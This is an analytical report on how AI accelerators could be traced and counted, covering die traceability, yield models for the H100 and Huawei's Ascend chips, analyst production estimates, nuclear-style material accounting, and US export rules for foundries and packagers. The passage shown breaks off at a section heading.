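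Tracking is weakest at handovers between companies. Semiconductor Engineering's *Extreme Ancestry* (2022) describes how the trail can be lost each time a product changes physical form if the companies do not carefully document the labels on incoming and outgoing products. A lack of common data formats makes this worse. Until a unit has a physical mark, its origin can be traced only through accurate records, which are harder to keep when the chip also changes owner.

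Around 2020, when the T23 standard was new, Semiconductor Engineering reported that packages did not need identifiers linked to those of the chips inside, because nobody had required that outsiders be able to read them. Suppliers did not normally share data either. SEMI acknowledges that companies' unwillingness to share device information had hindered end-to-end tracing, and presents its standards as a solution. T23 gives companies a common way to refer to a device, but it cannot make them willing to share information about it. Their reasons for secrecy are mostly commercial.

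Packages with dies from several factories combine all of these problems. Semiconductor Engineering gives the example of a module with four dies and ten identifiers: two for each die, from the fab and wafer test, and two for the module, from assembly and its own test. The dies may come from companies with different systems, so a single missing link can leave one die without a history while the other three are fully documented.

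### One accelerator, traced backwards

Suppose an inspector has an H100 and wants to know which wafers it came from. TSMC made the logic die and packaged the chip. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* connects SK Hynix's HBM3 memory with NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the family that includes the H100, so suppose the memory is from SK Hynix. If the companies keep records as Huntley and Amkor describe, the inspector would need the following.

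| Starting point | Record that gives the next link | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on the package | Marking record, with the code of the package substrate | TSMC, as packager |
| Package substrate | Assembly record, with the logic die and memory stacks on that substrate | TSMC, as packager |
| Logic die | Wafer map and test results, with the wafer and the position on it | TSMC, or whichever company tested the wafer |
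| Logic wafer | MES history, with the lot, machines, recipes and dates | TSMC, as foundry |
| Memory stack | Stacking record, then the maps and histories of the wafers behind each memory die | SK Hynix |
| Customer for the finished unit | Sales and delivery records | NVIDIA and its distributors |

TSMC appears in most rows because it both makes the logic and does the advanced packaging, which removes one handover between companies. Its fabs and packaging plants may well use separate systems, though. For accelerators that Amkor or SPIL packages in the United States, the first two rows would belong to a different company from the fourth.

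The path also has more branches than the table shows. In TSMC's CoWoS process, machines place the logic and memory on another wafer, which holds the wiring between them, and then cut that wafer too. The memory stack contains several dies that may come from different wafers. One H100 can therefore be traced to many wafers, most of which contain no computing logic.

The inspector could check part of the trail independently by reading the logic die's ECID and comparing it with the assembly record. Reading the ECID requires powering the chip and running the right program. Cankaya notes that an inspector can do this through test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. If the ECID and the record disagree, either the packager made a mistake or there is a more serious problem.

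According to Huntley's description for SEMI, a module's designer is normally the one who can see its full manufacturing history. When a module fails, the designer sends its identifier to the packager under an existing contract and confidentiality agreement. The packager replies with its own manufacturing report and the identifiers of the parts inside. The designer then contacts each foundry separately, and the foundries report directly to the designer, because the packager may not know what the dies do and the designer may prefer to keep it that way. For an H100, then, NVIDIA would have the complete history, if any company does. A government that wanted that history would have to get it from NVIDIA or obtain each company's records and join them itself.

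A trace starts from a chip that somebody already has, whereas a count has to start from the wafers and follow every die forward. Siemens draws a similar distinction between tracing, which looks back to a device's origin, and tracking, which follows it to the next step. It says most fabs do one well and struggle with the other. John O'Donnell, head of the data company yieldHUB, told Semiconductor Engineering that his customers could trace a die from a module back to its wafer test within seconds. To produce a count, companies would also have to account for the dies that nobody has tried to trace, including those that passed the wafer test but were lost in assembly or are still in a warehouse waiting to be packaged.

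## How well do wafer counts convert into a number of AI accelerators?

Tracking every die through production would give an exact count, but an outsider is more likely to get a number of wafers. Converting that number into accelerators requires knowing how many dies fit on a wafer, what share of them work and how many survive packaging. Simple geometry gives the number that fit, but the share that work is much harder to estimate because it changes over time and companies rarely publish it.

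### Dies per wafer and yield

Rectangular dies cannot fill a round wafer. To estimate how many fit, engineers divide the wafer's area by the die's area and subtract an allowance for the incomplete dies around the rim:

N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The allowance is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. NVIDIA (2022) gives the area of the H100's logic die as 814 mm², so a 300 mm wafer has room for 86.8 minus 23.4, or about 63 candidate dies. Epoch AI assumes the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, which lowers the figure to about 60. Anyone with the wafer map can count the positions directly.

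How many of the 63 work depends on defects. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* starts from a chip with n components, each of which fails with a small probability p. When n is very large and p very small, the number of faults per chip follows a Poisson distribution, and the yield is the probability of getting none:

Y = e^(−AD)

A is the die's area in square centimeters, and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter. For the H100, A is 8.14. If D is 0.1, the average die has 0.81 defects, the yield is 44%, and a wafer gives about 28 good dies. If D is 0.05, the yield is 67% and a wafer gives about 42.

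The Poisson model assumes that defects land independently of one another. In practice they tend to cluster, and when several land on one die they spoil only that die, so the true yield is higher. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* describes the Poisson predictions for large chips as badly pessimistic. The usual correction lets the expected number of faults vary from chip to chip, which leads to the negative binomial model:

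Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

A low α means strong clustering, and when α is above 4 or 5, clustering has little effect. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for products built from several dies, uses this formula and describes it as one of the most widely used. *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, applies the formula to each layer of the chip and multiplies the results. *CATCH* also replaces A with the critical area, the part of the die where a defect would cause a fault.

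With α set to 3, the two models compare as follows for the H100's die.

| Defects per cm² | Poisson yield | Good dies per wafer | Negative binomial yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 42 | 68% | 43 |
| 0.10 | 44% | 28 | 49% | 31 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 12 | 27% | 17 |

The choice of yield model matters a good deal when a process has many defects, but hardly at all when it has few. In an analysis of Huawei's chips, Epoch AI assumes that a 137 mm² phone processor yields 70% and calculates, using the Poisson model, that an 800 mm² die with the same defect density would yield 12%. The negative binomial model with α = 3 gives 19%, which means about 50% more working dies from the same wafers.

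### What a wafer total leaves open

Suppose an outsider knows only that a foundry has finished 1,000 wafers of H100 dies. Those wafers hold 63,000 candidate dies, of which 28,000 or 42,000 could be good, depending on a defect density that the outsider cannot see. The 14,000 difference is almost three times the 5,000 chips that Scher and Thiergart thought could contribute to a large training run from a distance.

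If defects struck dies independently, chance would typically change the number of good dies from 1,000 wafers by only about 125, so it explains very little of the gap. The gap comes from not knowing the average yield, so it does not shrink as a share of output when the fab makes more wafers. At 10,000 wafers, it is 140,000 dies.

An old yield figure is unreliable because fabs get better at a process as they run it. An inspector who kept using a yield of 44% after the fab had halved its defect density would undercount the good dies by a third. Epoch AI, which has to estimate from public specifications, analysts and press reports, allows for yields of 50% to 85% on advanced processes, with larger dies toward the lower end. For the H100's die, that means 32 to 54 good dies per wafer, so the lower-yield case in the worked example is slightly below Epoch's range.

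The example also makes the task easier by assuming the outsider already knows that the wafers carry H100 dies. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI accelerators used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, and that Apple alone probably used more 3 nm family wafers than all four combined. Epoch's quarterly figures add up to about 3.4 million TSMC wafers in the 3 nm and 5 nm families that year. One percent of those is 34,000 wafers, enough for 1 million to 1.4 million dies of the H100's size. Assigning 1% of wafers to the wrong product group would therefore make the accelerator total wrong by about a tenth.

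Outsiders have to estimate even the wafer total. TSMC reports its revenue for each process generation, and Epoch AI divides this by an assumed price per wafer, which is $17,000 to $22,000 at 3 nm. Epoch AI's estimates for the four quarters of 2025 were 4% to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

The problem is just as bad at SMIC, where an inspector could know the exact number of wafers produced and still have little idea how many accelerators came from them. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (SemiAnalysis, 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and calculated that a single-digit percentage of it could produce more than a million dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Textbook formulas give a similar result. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and a wafer has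 room for about 80 such dies. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a Mizuho Securities estimate that the 910C's yield is around 30%. If that figure applies to individual dies, a wafer gives 24 good ones, and a million would take about 42,000 wafers, or 8% of a year's output at that capacity.

### Dies that partly work

The yield formulas treat each die as either good or dead, but large chips are often partly defective and still usable. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers add spare cores, wires and links so that a chip can bypass a defective part. The spares take up area and use power, which limits how many are worth adding.

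According to NVIDIA, the full H100 die has 144 processing blocks, but the main version of the product uses 132 and the version for standard PCIe slots uses 114. The full die also supports six memory stacks, and both products have five. NVIDIA does not say why in its description of the chip, but the obvious benefit is that it can switch off a few defective blocks and still sell the die.

Selling dies that have defects can change the count a lot. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 35 of the 63 dies on a wafer have at least one defect. If NVIDIA could sell a third of those, the wafer would give about 40 usable dies, nearly as many as a wafer with half the defect density and no salvage. So an analyst who knew the defect density exactly, but not the share of defective dies sold, could still get the number of products badly wrong.

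Salvage also means that accelerators with the same die design can differ in computing power. In NVIDIA's preliminary figures, the main H100 could perform 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and the PCIe version, which uses the same die design, could perform 1,600 trillion. A die may also work correctly but too slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that only about one in five of the dies SMIC made for the Chinese designer Cambricon met Cambricon's criteria. It lists defects and missed frequency and voltage targets among the possible reasons, and says that some of the rejected dies might be usable in lesser products. Defect formulas cannot predict how many dies will miss a speed target, because the number depends on where the company sets the target.

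### Losses in packaging

Dies that passed wafer test can still be lost in assembly, which causes faults such as failed tiny solder connections, according to Liu and colleagues. According to *Chiplet Actuary*, multiplying the yields of the wafer, die, packaging and test stages gives the overall yield of a traditional chip, but this does not work for products with several dies because their manufacture is more complex.

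Epoch AI handles this by treating a failed package as the loss of the logic die and memory inside it. Rearranged to start from wafers, and with the number of logic dies per package written separately, its formula is:

accelerators = W × N × Y × P ÷ k

W is the number of wafers, N the number of candidate dies per wafer, Y the die yield, P the packaging yield and k the number of logic dies in each accelerator. Since k is 1 for the H100 and 2 for Blackwell, a wafer supplies enough dies for about half as many Blackwell accelerators at the same die size and yield.

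Epoch AI estimates P at 95% to 99% for the mature form of TSMC's packaging process, which the H100 uses. That lowers each wafer's total by at most about two dies, far less than the 14-die difference between the totals for the two defect densities. The newer form that Blackwell needs had lower yields at first, and Epoch still models them as somewhat lower. In Liu and colleagues' model, a package may include spare dies in case some fail during bonding, and it counts as working if enough of its dies work. For a product with spare dies, k does not equal the number of dies the packager used.

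### Checking the count against other records

Die-level test results remove most of the uncertainty, because adding up the passing dies on each wafer map gives the number of good dies without a yield estimate. The packager's records of dies received should match that total after adjusting for dies in stock. If the test codes separate full-specification dies from partly working ones, the same file also shows how many partly working dies could be salvaged.

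Without those files, an outsider can look at the memory and packaging that every accelerator also needs. An H100 has five memory stacks and a Blackwell GPU has eight, so a million H100s need five million stacks, plus any lost in failed packages. The memory makers' figures also come from separate records than the foundry's. Memory and packaging are also much more specific to AI than logic wafers are. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big US designers used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value and about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but 10% of its advanced logic.

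Packaging capacity sets an upper limit on accelerator output, and the limit is closer to the actual count when the plants are busier. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% or 99% of CoWoS capacity around the turn of 2025, so the limit nearly matched the count. TSMC then expanded capacity, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the remaining capacity was idle or used for other customers.

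The scarcest input limits production. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, but they expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascends in total because there was not enough memory to go with the dies. A count based on SMIC's good dies alone would have been much too high.

Comparing inputs can also reveal a buyer missing from the count. Epoch AI subtracts the memory that the four designers should have needed from its estimate of world supply. In the last quarter of 2024, the remainder jumped to 36% of supply, about $2.65 billion. US controls on selling this memory to China were due at the end of December, and Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling it. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent them about 7 million stacks in December, worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion at Epoch's assumed prices.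 In the next quarter, the remainder fell to 15%.

That is encouraging, though Epoch already knew of the stockpiling when it interpreted the figure. Epoch also warns that the remainder includes idle capacity, smaller designers and errors in Epoch's own estimates, and that results for single quarters are sensitive to assumptions about timing. An error of a few weeks in the lag between making a wafer and selling the accelerator can move a large amount of demand from one quarter to another.

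### Estimates compared with company disclosures

Most published estimates of accelerator numbers start from financial figures rather than wafer counts. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates how many flagship chips each major designer has sold. For NVIDIA, it splits the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing among chip models, using comments from earnings calls, and divides each model's share by its estimated average price. Epoch AI notes that the split is least certain in quarters when NVIDIA is selling several generations at once.

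Epoch AI compared its model's estimates with figures from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Huang counted each of the two dies in a Blackwell package as a GPU, so his Blackwell figure corresponds to 3 million packages. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, about 7% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell packages, 15% too low, although the total was within about 2%. The Hopper comparison is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy because Epoch had raised its assumed Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's figures. Epoch suspects that it assigned some revenue to the wrong generation or set its Blackwell prices slightly too high.

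The estimate for Amazon was less accurate. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the total number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, based mainly on satellite images and statements about two large data centers and on guesses about their share of the total. In February Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed," and Epoch adopted that figure, which made its original estimate 1.8 times the revised one. Even after Epoch rebuilt the data-center model, its central figure was 1.9 million, with a 90% range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. A Morgan Stanley forecast based on TSMC's packaging allocations was much closer. It predicted 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for 2025, and adding the roughly 300,000 in Epoch's revised figures for 2024 gives a total of about 1.4 million. This single case is weak evidence that estimates based on chip production are more accurate than estimates based on data centers.

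Agreement among analysts is weaker evidence than a company's disclosure. Epoch AI is fairly confident in its annual component estimates, partly because they match those of several banks and industry analysts. For example, it estimates that NVIDIA used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. But Epoch uses the trade site SemiWiki both as a source for total packaging capacity and as a check on its results. Other analysts probably rely on the same earnings calls and on one another, so they could easily all be wrong in the same direction.

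Sales figures can also undercount production because they leave out unsold chips. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that NVIDIA had about 700,000 H200s, an upgraded version of the H100, in stock at the end of 2025. After the United States restricted the H20, a weaker model for China, NVIDIA wrote off stock that Epoch estimates at 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Epoch adds both groups to its production figures, and TSMC's records should include all of these chips.

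### How many chips has Huawei made?

For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' figures, which vary much more. Its sources include estimates from the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department. These and Mizuho's are the published estimates for 2025.

| Source | 910B | 910C | All Ascends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
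| Mizuho Securities | – | – | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | about 300,000 | – |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI's synthesis | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |

The highest total is four times the lowest. Epoch AI leans toward Patel and colleagues because they give far more detail than the others, whose numbers were mostly made public through news reports. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. That would explain much of the gap, since Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. If so, the estimates differ partly because they count different things. Even accurate records from SMIC would not include the TSMC dies.

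Forecasts for 2026 changed even more. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign memory and CXMT, China's leading memory maker, to supply only about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Later that month, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025), Bloomberg reported a plan for about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Each 910C uses two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make far fewer than 1.6 million accelerators. Epoch AI's median estimate in 2026 was 1.5 million finished units, the same number Huawei expected to ship, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

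Epoch breaks down the 1.5 million units by the memory they use. About 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, close to what Patel and colleagues had predicted from that source. Another 430,000 use stockpiled memory or memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use memory smuggled in 2026. The remaining 750,000 are a new model, the Ascend 950PR, that probably uses a slower and more common type of memory. Patel and colleagues had judged that type unsuitable for leading AI models, but Huawei designed a chip for the part of the work that needs less memory speed. A count based on high-bandwidth memory would therefore miss half of Huawei's output for the year.

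A correct total still needs a breakdown by model, because models differ in computing power. Epoch expects NVIDIA to make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, so Huawei's count is about a quarter of NVIDIA's. But Huawei's chips are equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s and NVIDIA's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of NVIDIA's total.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have a standard way to compare what a plant should contain with what it does contain. They divide sites into areas, and the operator keeps a separate account for each. The formula, as set out in the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, is:

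MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in parentheses is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for." The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the same quantity the "inventory difference" and notes that a positive result implies a loss and a negative one a gain.

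In a plant that processes uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid, material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never zero. Every weighing and chemical analysis has some error, and the NRC also lists recording mistakes and material left in equipment where nobody can measure it. The operator therefore combines the uncertainties of all four terms in the MUF calculation into a standard deviation, σ_MUF, which inspectors use to judge whether the MUF is too large. IAEA guidance usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. If σ_MUF is 2 kg and the errors follow a bell curve, a 5% false-alarm rate puts the alarm threshold at about 3.3 kg, and a real loss of that size would go unnoticed half the time. This is one reason inspectors do not rely on accounts alone. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* describes the use of seals and cameras alongside the accounts.

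The Department of Energy says that material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero at nuclear sites that handle only whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and that any other result needs investigation. Chips are also whole items that can be counted without weighing, so measurement error can't explain a missing one.

Suppose a packaging plant starts the month with 2,000 good H100 dies, receives 28,000, ships 25,000 in finished packages and scraps 1,000 in failed ones. It should have 4,000 left. If staff count 3,960, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 dies. That is 0.14% of the month's receipts and might not worry a plant manager, but it is more than twice the sixteen H100s that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored sites. The missing dies would still need memory and packaging before they could work as accelerators.

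Another advantage a fab has over a chemical plant is that its tracking system should record which carrier holds each unfinished wafer. Outsiders have to guess how far along unfinished goods are. NVIDIA's accounts showed $8.8 billion of them in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that about 70% had reached packaging, with a range of 55% to 82%.

Company reports occasionally contain enough data for a rough comparison of chips made, sold and held in stock. Cambricon disclosed that it made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436, so its stock should have grown by 10,237 if it scrapped none and kept none for its own use. Epoch AI calculates from the reported growth rates that the company made about 25,000 units and sold about 39,000 in 2024, which would have reduced its stock by almost 14,000. But these totals combine data-center accelerators with small, cheap chips for other devices, so an auditor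 could not use them to check accelerators alone. That would require separate accounts for each model, and even those would not cover chips after they were sold.

The comparison with nuclear accounting fails on yield because nuclear operators have to keep scrap uranium in their accounts, while chip companies normally count only good dies, which are those that passed a test whose limits the company set. If the balance starts from wafers and includes only good dies, uncertainty about yield takes the place of measurement error. That uncertainty is large, at 14,000 dies per 1,000 wafers in the H100 example. The solution is to account for all 63 die positions on every wafer, including the rejects, and to keep either the rejected dies or proof of their destruction. Factories already record the positions for their own purposes, but they have much less commercial reason to track the scrap.

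## What do US export rules already make foundries and packaging firms verify?

TSMC probably had a full production history, including the lot, wafer, test result and customer, for the die that TechInsights found in Huawei's Ascend 910B in 2024, but the customer was not Huawei. According to Reuters, TechInsights alerted TSMC, which informed the US Commerce Department. Reuters later reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the Bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, and that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied ever having a business relationship with Huawei.

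Patel and colleagues put the number of dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC at more than 2.9 million, which suggests that the die in that one product was not an isolated case. If these were the 665 mm² dies used in the Ascend 910C, with about 80 to a wafer, they would have taken at least 36,000 wafers, or between 43,000 and 73,000 at the yields Epoch AI assumes for advanced processes. A fab does not lose track of that many wafers, so anyone adding up TSMC's output would have counted them all but credited them to the wrong company.

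This error would not have affected a world total, but an estimate of China's AI hardware that left out Huawei's purchases would have been short by enough dies for about 1.4 million 910Cs. A laboratory exposed the error by examining a finished chip, and TSMC's records became useful only once someone knew which die to look up.

In November 2024, according to Reuters, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers AI chips made at 7 nm or below. In January 2025, the department added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive US-controlled goods. In April, Reuters reported that the department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, since the rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. The investigation was about whether TSMC had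 known enough about its customer, not about TSMC's wafer counts.

### Red Flag 19

In US export rules, a "red flag" is a circumstance that obliges the seller to ask questions before shipping. Red Flag 19, which BIS introduced in October 2023, applied to any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer claimed about its performance. A foundry making such a product had to ask about the end use, end user and destination. If the answers did not resolve the concern, it was supposed to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license.

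By the start of 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that this flag was not enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors also exceeded the legal performance limits, and the flag did not help a foundry judge its customer's claims about those chips. The flag also depended on high-bandwidth memory, which a foundry that ships unpackaged dies never sees.

The Entity List had a similar weakness, because a listed company can act through an unlisted one without being identified. BIS had added 13 Chinese developers of advanced chips to the list when it introduced Red Flag 19. In 2025, BIS wrote that it had observed persistent efforts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

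### Restricted until shown otherwise

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 reversed the burden of proof. Until then, a foundry could ship an order unless something about it looked wrong. The rule presumes that every logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or newer process, or with non-planar transistors, falls under 3A090.a, the US control list entry for the most powerful AI chips, and is meant for data centers. Unless the foundry or packaging firm can show otherwise, it has to follow every rule for such chips, including the license requirement.

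The rule reaches factories in Taiwan and South Korea because the United States claims legal authority over foreign products made with American technology, software or tools, and BIS considers it extremely hard to make chips this powerful without them. The rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply by January 31, according to WSGR's *New BIS Rule Expands Export Controls and Due Diligence Requirements* (2025). BIS published a correction in February.

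Most chips from these processes are phone processors, laptop chips and other products not meant for data centers, so foundries need a quick way to clear them. The rule lets them rely on the designer if BIS considers the designer trustworthy. Otherwise, whoever packages the chip can attest that it has too few transistors to be an advanced AI chip. The packager must be either a foundry that does its own packaging outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, or a packaging firm that BIS has approved.

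The presumption matters mainly when a foundry sends a chip to its designer or to a packaging firm. Manufacturers' own tracking is weakest at these handovers between companies. The presumption does not cover finished servers and other computers that have their own entries on the control list.

### Counting transistors with a ruler

The rule relies on the process node and transistor count because manufacturers can determine both themselves, but they often have to take the customer's word for a chip's performance.

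Nobody has to count real transistors. For each die, the rule defines an approximate count:

transistors ≈ density × area

The density is the number of transistors per square millimeter that the process can produce, and the area is the die's area in square millimeters. The attestation overcomes the presumption if the transistor count for the whole package is below 30 billion.

At a density of 90 million transistors per square millimeter, close to the figure usually quoted for TSMC's 7 nm process, the limit of 30 billion transistors corresponds to roughly 333 mm² of silicon. A 137 mm² phone processor would have about 12 billion, well under the limit, while a 665 mm² Ascend die would have about 60 billion, twice the limit. If the rule had been in force when TSMC took the Sophgo orders, TSMC would have needed a license to fill them because of the die's size alone, even if nobody knew about Huawei.

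A teardown laboratory can also determine the process and die size from the finished product, so every chip sold under a false attestation contains evidence that it was false.

The approximation tends to overstate the true number, because designers rarely pack transistors as tightly as the process allows. Overstating is the safer error for a rule meant to catch AI chips, but it burdens honest designers on the newest processes. At 200 million transistors per square millimeter, a density typical of 3 nm, even a fairly small 150 mm² die reaches the limit.

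This is probably why the limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. BIS's explanation of the rule gives no figure for 2028. The limit for chips with high-bandwidth memory stays at 30 billion.

BIS claims only that a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors is very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. A higher count does not identify an AI accelerator, because big processors for games or ordinary servers also exceed 30 billion. For chips over the limit, BIS therefore has to rely on who designed them.

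### Whose word BIS accepts

The January 2025 rule named 33 approved designers. They include NVIDIA, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Marvell, Microsoft and Meta, which together design most of the world's AI accelerators, and less obvious companies such as Boeing and Block. A committee of US agencies chose them after reviewing their export history, ownership, chip purchases and ability to prevent diversion. A chip from an approved designer doesn't trigger the presumption, whatever its size.

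BIS also approved 24 packaging firms, including Amkor, ASE, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, any of which can attest to a transistor count. To join either list, other firms must submit an application that describes their ownership and how they keep records. The committee can consider whether to visit the applicant first, which is probably the closest these provisions come to an inspection. Approved firms must report material changes promptly and keep the records behind their applications, which BIS can request in an investigation. BIS can suspend or revoke approval.

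Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country cannot join either list. BIS reasoned that such companies risk "facing significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries in order to obtain restricted chips. This concern is more about governments than companies, and Chinese officials could raise the same concern about a list of vetted American firms.

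The rule calls a middle group, between the vetted and the excluded, authorized designers. A designer qualifies if it is headquartered in Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries, has no ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country, and agrees to let the foundry report on its orders. BIS wanted most trade to continue without licenses, and designers from these places account for the vast majority of the foundries' revenue.

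Originally, a designer could keep this status from April 13, 2026 only if it applied for full approval, and then for no more than 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), issued that April, moved the date to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to produce about 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

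### Quarterly reports of quantities

In return for treating authorized designers more lightly, BIS requires foundries to report their chip sales to these designers each quarter. The reports cover every category of chip that falls, or is presumed to fall, under 3A090.a, and list the designer, the product name, the quantity, and the model number if the foundry knows it. The first report, for sales from January 31 to April 30, 2025, was due on May 31, 2025, and later ones are due a month after each quarter ends. By the end of November 2026, foundries with such customers should have filed seven reports.

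The foundry submits a vetting form for each designer along with the numbers. On it, the foundry records whether the designer looks like a genuine business, whether any party to the transaction appears on US screening lists, and whether there are warning signs, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. If an answer raises a concern that the foundry cannot explain, it has to investigate before going ahead.

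BIS put the duty on foundries because few of them can make such chips, while designers and packagers are numerous. This duty is the most encouraging part of the rule for counting accelerators, because foundries must sort their sales by designer and product and report the quantities to the government within a month, using data from the systems they already use to run the business.

Foundries report only on chip designers with "authorized" status, and they can stop reporting on a designer once it gains "approved" status. NVIDIA, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon were approved from the start, so unless BIS asks for more, the reports leave out nearly all of the accelerators that a worldwide count would need to cover.

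The reports are also likely to cover fewer designers over time. An authorized designer that applies on the last day of 2026 keeps its status until late June 2027. If BIS has approved the designer by then, the reports on it end; otherwise, its large chips need another way to overcome the presumption. After that, only recent applicants would appear in the reports. BIS reserved the right to impose reporting requirements on approved designers and packagers that raise national security concerns, so extending the reports to NVIDIA would require a change of policy more than new procedures at the foundries.

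The reported figure also covers only sales, so it leaves out dies that the foundry has made but not yet sold. If the foundry sells unpackaged dies, the figure is not a count of accelerators. The packaging firm knows how many dies ended up in working products, but it does not have to file the quarterly report.

### Testing chips for China, and a cap that needs a count

In January 2026 the government made some sales to China easier. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export NVIDIA's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, if the exporter meets certain conditions. Two of these conditions involve a kind of verification that the foundry rule lacks.

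The policy covers chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's preliminary figure for the H100 is 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 16,000.

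A laboratory must confirm such figures before any shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It checks processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips. This is the first time these rules have required someone other than the customer or a supplier to examine the product itself.

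The laboratory may test a representative sample that it picks from each batch. If 1% of the chips in a large batch did not match the application, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 would miss them 5% of the time. Sampling is good enough to show that a batch consists of H200s, which is the purpose of the test, but it cannot show how many batches there were.

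The rules also cap total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there. An exporter therefore has to tell the government, when it applies, how many units it has shipped to US commercial customers. NVIDIA reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. To send them all to China, it would need to have shipped at least 1.4 million to US customers for use there.

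The cap depends on two counts, and the count of chips sent to China is more reliable. The government can follow it closely because the relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States. Chips sent to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. An H200 that TSMC packaged in Taiwan has to enter the United States, join the laboratory's batch and leave again under a license, which creates customs records in both directions.

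The American count is less reliable. The exporter supplies it and can sell more to China if the number is higher. The count includes only chips for use in the United States, and the exporter knows where chips will be used mostly from what its customers tell it. Every two chips wrongly included would allow one more to go to China. BIS plans to routinely confirm the relevant parts of these certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate." Those methods could include asking TSMC how many H200s it has packaged, a number that the exporter's American and Chinese shipments together could not exceed.

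Exporters also have to certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. Whether that is true depends on how TSMC divides its wafers among customers and what it would have made otherwise. Outside analysts can't agree on TSMC's total wafer output to within a few percent, so checking this claim would probably require the foundry's own production plans.

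### The rule of November 2026

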